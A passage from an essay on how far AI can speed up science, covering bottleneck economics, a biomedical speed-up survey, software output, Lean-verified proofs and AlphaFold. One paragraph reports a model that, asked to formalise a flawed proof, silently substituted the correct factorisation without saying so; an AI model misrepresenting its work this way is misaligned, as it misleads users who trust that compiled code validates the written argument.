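| −2.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Output has a limit, however much thinking is added, when ρ is negative, but not when ρ is zero or higher. The two sides can therefore agree on how capable AI will become and still disagree about what it will do for science.

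In a footnote on physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the borderline case, setting ρ to zero, and gave thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. They calculated that if laboratories did not grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive effort would have to be 3.7 times as large, and effort would then have to grow about 43% faster. These increases are small when effort is growing ten-million-fold. With ρ at −1 and the same weight, however, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold. In their model, that would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, and no improvement in AI could bring a century of progress in a decade unless the physical side of research expanded too.

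In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a harsher assumption, that AI researchers do the easily divided tasks first and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. The speed of progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

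The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out the implications of such limits for AI in 2019. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises their model as showing that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti extended the approach to many essential tasks, and call the scarce ones weak links. Even if every other task had unlimited output, a single weak link would still limit total output.

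For their main calculation, Jones and Tonetti assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3, the top row of the table. They cited a review of many studies that found an elasticity of about 0.3 between machines and workers, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7, and argued that the elasticity between individual tasks should be no higher. They also noted that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. Their model predicts such a fall when something becomes abundant and its complements do not.

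These figures describe machines and workers in the whole economy, and reasoning may replace experiments much more or less easily. This surely varies by field, so no single value of ρ describes science. Parts of mathematics involve hardly any physical work, while a study of ageing involves a lot, and reasoning can replace very little of it. Nobody has measured ρ for a country of geniuses.

Even so, they forecast that growth will speed up slowly. If AI continues past patterns of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They marked the paper as preliminary and warned that the numbers might change. In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) wrote that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.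 In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thought that economists and AI companies differ in outlook largely because of how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

### An estimate for biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could speed up different parts of real laboratory work. It divides a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and counts only the running of experiments as physical. The researchers searched five years of publications, up to March 2025, and found 20 measured or claimed speed-ups in 16 sources.

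The speed-ups fell into two clusters. Tools that assist people typically made tasks less than three times as fast, with speed-ups of 1.3 times for consulting, 1.7 for professional writing and 2.2 for programming. The speed-ups reported for fully automated systems were much larger. One system wrote a scientific encyclopaedia article in eight minutes, while human editors say they need 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist that handled 16 samples at a time ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as doing them by hand. Hebenstreit and colleagues took a factor of two from the lower cluster as the speed-up from current AI, for both cognitive and physical tasks. For a future AI that works almost without supervision, they chose 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones.

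The higher speed-up figures deserve caution. One comes from a doctoral student's anecdote about repeating years of work in a week. Another comes from a commercial robotic laboratory, which claims to generate data 90 times as fast as usual but only to halve the time to publication. A large speed-up on one task can make little difference to how long the whole project takes.

Hebenstreit and colleagues applied their factors to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten. The last row of the table extends their calculation to its limit.

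| Thinking | Physical work | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Unchanged | 25 times as fast | 27.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 times as fast | Unchanged | 12.2 | 3 |
| 100 times as fast | 25 times as fast | 3.6 | 10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3 | 12 |

The fixed three months take up a twelfth of the original project but five sixths of the fastest realistic version, so making AI even faster at that point would shorten the project very little.

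To check this against experience, they surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led studies published in top journals. Those projects had taken six years on average, twice as long as the made-up one. Experiments took 20 months. Reading, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, which most people would consider the creative part of science, together took only about 11 months.

Hebenstreit and colleagues classify 73% of the time as cognitive, but this includes nearly 14 months of publication and two of ethics approval, much of which is waiting. They cite a finding that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a report in each round. If everything they call cognitive took no time, the average project in the study would finish 3.6 times as fast, but only twice as fast if publication and ethics approval still took as long as they do now. A large part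 of the estimated gain therefore depends on institutions changing their procedures.

The researchers then judged the estimated maximum speed-ups for their own projects, assuming that everyone involved, including ethics committees and journal editors, had the same powerful AI. All seven who answered thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high for experiment design, and seven of eight thought it was too high for hypothesis generation. Seven of eight also thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. They were more receptive to the estimates for routine work. Five of the eight found a hundredfold speed-up of data analysis plausible, and two thought the estimates for writing and publishing were too low.

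They also rated 12 possible limits. The table groups their answers.

| Possible limit | Major or crucial | Moderate | Minor or insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific community's ability to absorb new tools | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Human ethical judgment | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological and physical time limits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Input data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Institutional adaptation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Human accountability | 4 | 1 | 3 |
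| Empirical validation | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety and security | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Managing large volumes of data | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Human strategic direction | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Resources and infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coordination among those involved | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Social constraints were the only limit that none of the eight researchers dismissed. They disagreed about the time biological processes take, which three called crucial and one called insignificant, presumably because their projects differed. Most saw little need for humans to set the direction of research, which seems inconsistent with their doubts that AI would speed up hypotheses and design. Eight people are too few to settle these questions, and one of them expected most of his or her own estimates to turn out wrong.

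### Software, where the speed-up came first

Software is a useful test because AI sped up coding before it sped up most other work. Developing software doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients, so it should have fewer slow steps than biology.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The extra releases did not bring a matching increase in downloads.

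Amdahl's law can reproduce the software result if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then make releases 1.3 times as frequent, and even instantaneous coding would raise releases by less than 60%. This calculation is rough because the 180% increase in coding activity is the top of a range and may overstate the gain in speed, since AI can write a lot of code that adds little to the product.

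The gap between 180% and 30% does not show which of the other steps holds releases back. Code review is an obvious candidate, because someone has to read every extra page of code before it goes out. Developers also have to decide what to build and make the new code work with the old. Jones makes the same point about research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

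Bottlenecks that aren't physical can also limit a large speed-up. But they should be easiest to remove in software, because reviewing code and choosing features are cognitive work. If the pace of releases catches up with the pace of coding over the next few years, AI will probably have learned to do those steps too. That would be good news for mathematics and computer science, but we would learn little from it about how much AI can speed up experiments on animals.

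### How to get past the ceiling

The ceilings in these calculations hold only if the physical work stays the same. The optimists think that it will not, for three reasons.

One way to speed up discovery is to run more projects in parallel. If each 12-year project can be shortened only to 8.4 years, but ten times as many run at once, discoveries arrive ten times as often after the initial delay. This is how Amodei can accept an irreducible delay and still predict a tenfold rate. Cheap reasoning makes more laboratories worth paying for, but running ten times as many projects requires building roughly ten times as many laboratories.

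Parallel work can also shorten a single project. Suppose the eight physical years consist of four two-year experiments, and each result determines which of three possible experiments comes next. A laboratory could run every possible experiment from the start and finish in two years, but it would have to run 40 experiments (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) instead of four. This works only if the later experiments need nothing that the earlier ones produce, such as a new strain of mouse.

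Even then, some waiting cannot be shortened. One researcher in the biomedical survey mentioned the time it takes to draw blood from 200 people, and another mentioned an effect that appears only three months after treatment. Extra nurses could speed up the blood draws, but adding patients would not shorten the three-month wait.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of failed attempts, which may matter more than speed. Suppose the eight years of physical work consist of four two-year attempts, and only the last succeeds. If better judgment halves the number of attempts, the physical work falls to four years. If thinking is also ten times as fast, the project takes 4.4 years, a speed-up of 2.7, well above the supposed ceiling of 1.5. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, a team needs 1/q attempts on average, so doubling q halves the physical work.

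AI is more likely to be fast than to have that kind of judgment. Another researcher in the survey recalled a project that spent 12 months of experiments optimising the wrong thing, and doubted that an AI with human-level intellect would have avoided the mistake just by being faster. A robotic laboratory that runs day and night could also waste money faster than people do.

The most radical change would be to remove a step, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with a reliable simulation. Hebenstreit and colleagues left such changes out because they are hard to predict, and acknowledged that this limits the gains they report. In their fastest scenario, a project takes 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes. If a better method cut that wait to one month, the project would take 1.6 months and the speed-up would rise from 10-fold to about 22-fold, a larger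 gain than any further increase in thinking speed could achieve.

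## How far has AI got with problems a computer can check, and does the skill carry over?

Research in mathematics and algorithm design does not have to wait for experiments, because a computer can hold the problem, the attempted solutions and the test for whether a solution is right. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, treats these fields as an early view of what happens when the whole cycle of research runs at machine speed. If greater capability is enough to solve the open problems of any science, it should be enough in these fields.

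### Why a cheap check matters so much

A reliable check makes a low success rate tolerable, because a program can discard the failures without anyone reading them. If an AI solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 attempts. An unreliable check is far less useful. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, 1,000 attempts produce about ten right answers mixed with about 50 wrong ones, and a person has to sort them. A good check can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning during training.

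In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, a language model wrote short programs, another program scored what they produced, and the best programs went back to the model as a starting point. As DeBardeleben recounts, FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, which is to find how many points one can choose without any three lying in a line. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

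A faster-moving example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network in which no node has more than a given number of links and any two nodes are at most a given number of steps apart. With three links and two steps, the limit is ten nodes: a starting node, its three neighbours, and two more for each of those. A network that reaches this limit exists. For most larger combinations nobody knows the maximum, so researchers keep a table of the largest networks found. A computer can check a new entry by measuring the distances between its nodes.

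DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in 2026 up to October 7, spread over 80 of the table's 126 entries. He cautions that reporting in earlier years was incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the increase. A record also doesn't rule out a larger network.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Proofs are harder to check than networks because mathematicians write them in ordinary language and leave out steps that a specialist can fill in, so another specialist has to read them. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether the answers were correct without expert review.

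Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes much of this work. The user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, theorems already proved and a few standard axioms. Until very recently, writing such code was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026). AI models can now write millions of lines of it.

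Lean certifies the theorem in the code, which may not be the one people had in mind. So when volunteers examined a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November, they applied four tests, described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had to agree that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to match that statement exactly, and several independent checking programs had to accept the proof.

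Even when a proof passes all four tests, the explanation published with it may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. They asked the model to turn the proof into Lean. It returned code that compiled because it had used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the written argument was sound.

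Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that in general the task is even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a careful person or a good model from translating a particular paper faithfully.

### The Navier–Stokes result

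The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that such a flow can blow up. The solution is a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

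An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI's staff still steered the search. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to this one and later passed the most useful ideas between groups.

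The official Clay problem allows for an external force on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Most specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but not the most important one (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). Within two weeks of the announcement, three mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a very contrived force. The general strategy for building such a force came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years.

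The written proof also diverges from the Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues found when they compared the two. At one point the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the code needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and OpenAI has confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems sound, but the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other paper.

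### Four thousand problems at once

At the start of 2026, AI was solving open problems one at a time and rarely without help. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites the mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI tools had helped with about 50 of the many questions Paul Erdős left behind. The success rate per problem was only 1 to 2%, and solutions by AI alone had stopped appearing.

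That assessment was soon out of date. On May 20, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. Experts who studied the results complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, although OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

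On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. Including the number of attempts made the release more informative than a list of successes. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs.

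The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the cost per result would be about 11 times as high, but still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered repairs on this scale normal for advanced mathematics. But only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

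Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One specialist's sample can't settle the value of the whole release, but it suggests that the number of manuscripts overstates that value. Some of the results were major. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) highlighted a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the most famous open problem in the field.

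A stronger result followed about six weeks later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Separately, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

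Other claims from the same weeks had received less outside checking. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture (about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle) in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. In November it claimed to have found the exact theoretical limit on how efficiently computers can multiply large matrices, a question almost 60 years old. The source for that claim is *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian summary of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson now thinks a solution to P versus NP, the central open question of his field, may be getting closer.

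### Proofs ahead of understanding

Explaining proofs remained slow even after finding and checking them became fast. The table compares what machines had verified with what people could read by late November.

| Result | Formal proof | Explanation for people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | Lean code | A paper that differs from the code |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | About 1 million lines | 1,147 pages, unpublished when a committee accepted the result |
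| Riemann Hypothesis | About 17 million lines | A four-page note, and an outsider's unfinished 265-page guide |

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four known forces of nature. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to examine its claim that the theory is mathematically sound. They accepted the claim on November 10 after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The second half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", remains open. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thought the mass gap was probably far from being solved.

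Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge himself admitted presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. His work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. He had met the same difficulty in September, when he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to study fluids without viscosity. Lean confirmed their proof, but Buckmaster told Scientific American that the models' explanation in English was barely readable. The two men had to work through it step by step.

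How much mathematicians need to understand a proof depends on what they want from it. Some benefits require only certainty that a theorem is true. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis, and a correct proof would confirm all of them at once, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. But new methods come only when someone understands why the proof works. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that an OpenAI proof simplified his own research but gave him no reason he could understand for why the result was true. He said he did not know whether anybody understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy was happier, because AI had helped him solve a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. He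 thought he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

Formal acceptance is also slow by design. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize. Meanwhile, the same few experts have a lot of new work to read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts from the October release overwhelming.

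DeBardeleben objects to calling this a lasting bottleneck, because reviewing and explaining are also forms of reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. There are already signs of this. Rubinstein wrote his guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had a first draft of 164 pages within a day of the announcement and a second of 265 pages a day later. The second draft still reduced the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright, relying on the Lean code for the rest. A shortened version of the formal proof followed on November 25. Two days is a very short test, and the gap between proof and explanation may close over the next few years. But if mathematicians want to understand the result themselves, AI can't do that for them.

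### Does the skill carry over to work nobody can check?

Amodei's one stated doubt about the technology concerned tasks that no program can score in a few seconds, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. Patel took this doubt as a sign that models don't really generalise. People improve at tasks with and without clear feedback, he argued, so if models really generalised, there would be no reason to expect them to improve less at tasks without it.

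Amodei replied that models were already carrying over substantial skill from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, which was why he was almost sure of success. The failure he could imagine was a partial one, in which models mastered all the checkable tasks and many of the others, but not all.

Amodei based this on what happened when models were trained on text. GPT-1, in 2018, learned from a narrow selection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. Models began to generalise when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 a year later. Amodei remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was doing a crude linear regression, though it had never seen the task in that exact form. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it expands from mathematics contests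 to programming and then to many other tasks.

The comparison is weak in one respect, which is that reinforcement learning needs a reward for each new kind of task. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't have this problem, because the text already contains the right answer, so broadening that training mostly took more text. Where no program can supply a reward, developers can use ratings from people or other models. The model then learns to produce what the raters like, though this may be good enough. In his reply to Patel, Amodei gave no measurement of how much skill carries over.

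The best-known evidence against him comes from two systems that cpwalker discusses. Kosmos, built by the research organisations FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, is meant to carry out research on its own, from choosing a question to writing up the findings. In an October 2025 evaluation, it was 85% accurate on data analysis and 82% on reviewing literature, but only 57.9% when it had to explain what several results meant together.

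The drop fits Amodei's doubt, but mistakes in the findings behind Kosmos's conclusions could also explain much of it. If a conclusion depends on three independent findings, each with an 85% chance of being right, all three will be right only 61% of the time. Kosmos could therefore score close to what it did even if it reasoned perfectly from its findings. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would have to give Kosmos findings they knew to be correct and score only its interpretation.

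According to cpwalker's account of results from March 2026, Aletheia, a mathematical research agent from Google DeepMind, scored 95.1% on olympiad-level proofs and solved four open Erdős problems on its own. But when DeepMind examined 200 of Aletheia's candidate solutions to open problems, it found that 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't solve the problem its author had intended, and only 13 (6.5%) did.

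cpwalker takes the 6.5% as a sign of how badly AI does where checking is expensive. Most of the failures were simply bad proofs, though, and proofs are exactly what Lean can check. The models of last autumn also did far better on open problems, so the figure is no guide to current systems. The 50 correct but pointless answers are more relevant. Experts make a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof, which settled the question as Clay had worded it and left open the one they cared about. Passing a formal check gives a model no reason to notice the difference.

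Kosmos's figures are also more than a year old. A more recent sign of the same weakness came in November 2026, when the models failed to design useful tests of AI for METR.

Evidence on the other side has come mostly from cases where a model guessed something that was later proved. In February 2026, physicists reported that GPT-5.2 had noticed a pattern in how gluons (the particles that hold quarks together) scatter, a subject people had studied for 40 years. The model conjectured a general formula, and a proof followed. Zvi Bern of the University of California, Los Angeles, found it revolutionary that a machine could have such ideas, though not the ideas themselves. The unit-distance counterexample in May brought in ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Both were real insights, in fields where people could confirm them quickly.

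### Is guessing an explanation a different kind of thinking?

Some critics argue that AI lacks abduction, the search for a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished it from deduction and induction, and illustrated all three with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that all the beans in the bag are white can deduce that any handful from it is white, and this conclusion must be true if the premises are. Someone who takes several handfuls and finds only white beans may conclude by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. Someone who finds white beans on the table, next to a bag that contains only white beans, may guess by abduction that they came from the bag.

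cpwalker maps these onto AI training. A computer can check a deduction, and statistics can measure how well a pattern fits data, so models get a clear signal on both. There is no cheap signal for whether a new explanation is a good one. His example is the planet Mercury, whose orbit did not quite follow Newton's laws. Most physicists suspected an unseen planet, whereas Einstein proposed that mass curves space and time. In cpwalker's view, the data alone could not decide between them, and Einstein was guided by a preference for simple and unified theories.

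The example is less clear-cut than this. An unseen planet was a good guess, because the same reasoning about the orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. But by 1915 they had searched for the planet near Mercury for half a century without finding it. Einstein's theory also gave the right size for the discrepancy, with no parameters to adjust. The better explanation was hard to think of, but it could be tested once Einstein had it.

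Peirce's distinction is logically sound, since deduction preserves truth and abduction does not, however clever the reasoner. But it is a poor boundary between what AI can and can't do, because nearly every discovery involves more than one kind of reasoning. Mathematicians and models both have to guess which lemma might help before proving it, and the gluon formula was a conjecture before it was deduced. cpwalker concedes much of this and says current systems do "recombinative abduction", meaning that they form new hypotheses by connecting existing ideas.

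His remaining claim is that recombination may not be enough for the deepest discoveries, those that change how a field thinks. In February, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI could invent a concept as fruitful as the scheme, which transformed algebraic geometry in the 1960s. None of the autumn results clearly settles the question. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a strategy laid out by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the Yang–Mills proof built on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London considers the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built.

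But most human research also builds on other people's structures. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the Yang–Mills proof by the 1990s. If so, the proof needed more people able and willing to do very difficult work, but no new concept. AI that supplied this kind of labour in other sciences would be valuable even if it never invented a concept like the scheme.

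There is also some evidence that training methods hold back unusual ideas. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, observed in October 2025 that a model asked ten times for its thoughts on a chapter gives much the same answer each time. Li, Oh and Li later proved that a common training constraint, which keeps a model's output close to what it produced before, suppresses novelty even with an added reward for exploring. According to cpwalker, they also proposed a fix, so the problem looks more like a fault in current methods than a permanent limit.

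CRISPR, Amodei's own example, doesn't fit either side's account neatly. The step that took 25 years was guessing that a bacterial defence system could edit genes in general. A model might have guessed this earlier by connecting papers that few people had read together. Such a guess is verifiable in the sense that a biologist can test it, but the test takes place in living cells and can last for months, which is too slow for the kind of training in which a model attempts thousands of proofs an hour. And if a model produced 1,000 equally plausible guesses about bacterial proteins, a laboratory would still have to choose which few to try.

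## When can reasoning or simulation replace an experiment?

Biologists can reject a guess about a protein without running an experiment if a published measurement already contradicts it. Otherwise they need new measurements, and this bottleneck has at least four causes.

### Why thinking is sometimes not enough

The simplest reason an experiment may still be needed is that nobody has made the right measurement. Niko McCarty's essay *Levers for Biological Progress* (November 2024) gives the example of "glycoRNAs", RNA molecules that carry sugars and seem to play an important part in cell signalling. Biologists discovered them only recently because their methods for studying RNA had been filtering them out. An AI that had read every RNA dataset might have suspected that the methods were discarding something, but somebody would still have had to run an experiment to find out.

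In other cases the measurements exist but fit more than one theory. Suppose patients with a certain disease have high levels of some protein in their blood. The protein may cause the disease, or the disease may raise the protein. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two theories, A and B, in light of the data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both theories predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Blood samples from 10,000 more patients would not help, but an experiment that lowers the protein would. Reasoning can still help a little. A good analyst might realise that some people carry a gene variant that keeps the protein low from birth, and check whether they get the disease less often. But this works only if somebody has already recorded both the genes and the disease.

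A system can also be too complex or chaotic to compute, even when scientists know the laws behind it. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would then extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement offsets about ten doublings. Better reasoning with the same instruments would soon stop improving the forecast, so people would still have to wait to find out whether it rains on a particular day next spring.

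Lastly, some processes take a fixed time. Human cells divide about once a day, so growing a million from a single cell takes about 20 days. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes and reaches a million in under seven hours. The biologist Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that some mouse models of disease don't give a meaningful result until the animals have aged.

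A prediction can replace an experiment when enough similar measurements already exist and their results follow a stable pattern. The best example so far is predicting the shapes of proteins.

### What AlphaFold needed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it can do. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take a student an entire doctorate. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a shape from the amino acid sequence in seconds, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

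AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited structures since 1971. It also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein. From the known structures, AlphaFold learned to convert these patterns into 3D coordinates. In a blind contest in 2020, it predicted structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, and many of its predictions came close to laboratory accuracy. The results gave biologists good evidence of how far to trust AlphaFold before they began relying on it.

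Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AlphaFold did a billion years' worth of doctoral work in one year. The engineer Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the laboratory data used to train it took about 100,000 years of such work to produce. Together, these figures imply 10,000 years of output for each year of laboratory work. Neither figure is a measurement, and nobody would have paid a doctoral student to determine most of the predicted structures. AlphaFold still got an enormous amount out of the laboratory data, but it could not have been trained without that data.

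The same holds for weather forecasting. AI models have become very good at short-term forecasts, and Duraisamy attributes this to more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for combining them with readings from physical sensors.

Fast predictions can also make new kinds of search possible. Biologists usually find new enzymes by looking for amino acid sequences that resemble known ones, but this can miss distant relatives that have similar shapes and different sequences. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and her colleagues also searched using structures predicted by AlphaFold2. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, the predicted structures were key to finding previously unknown versions of Cas13, an enzyme from a CRISPR system.

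But AlphaFold solved only the problem of predicting a protein's static shape from its sequence. Proteins change shape and bind to one another, and we can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether blocking it would help a patient.

Designing a new protein also still requires laboratory tests, although better predictions reduce the number needed. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude used existing design software to make "binders", proteins that stick to a chosen target. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed 354 of the 1,320 designs, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The other 966 designs failed, and laboratory tests were the only way to identify them. About one design in four succeeded, compared with one in seven to ten in typical design work. If the targets were as hard as those in typical work, a laboratory could get the same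 number of binders from roughly half as many tests.

### Why a cell is harder to predict than a protein

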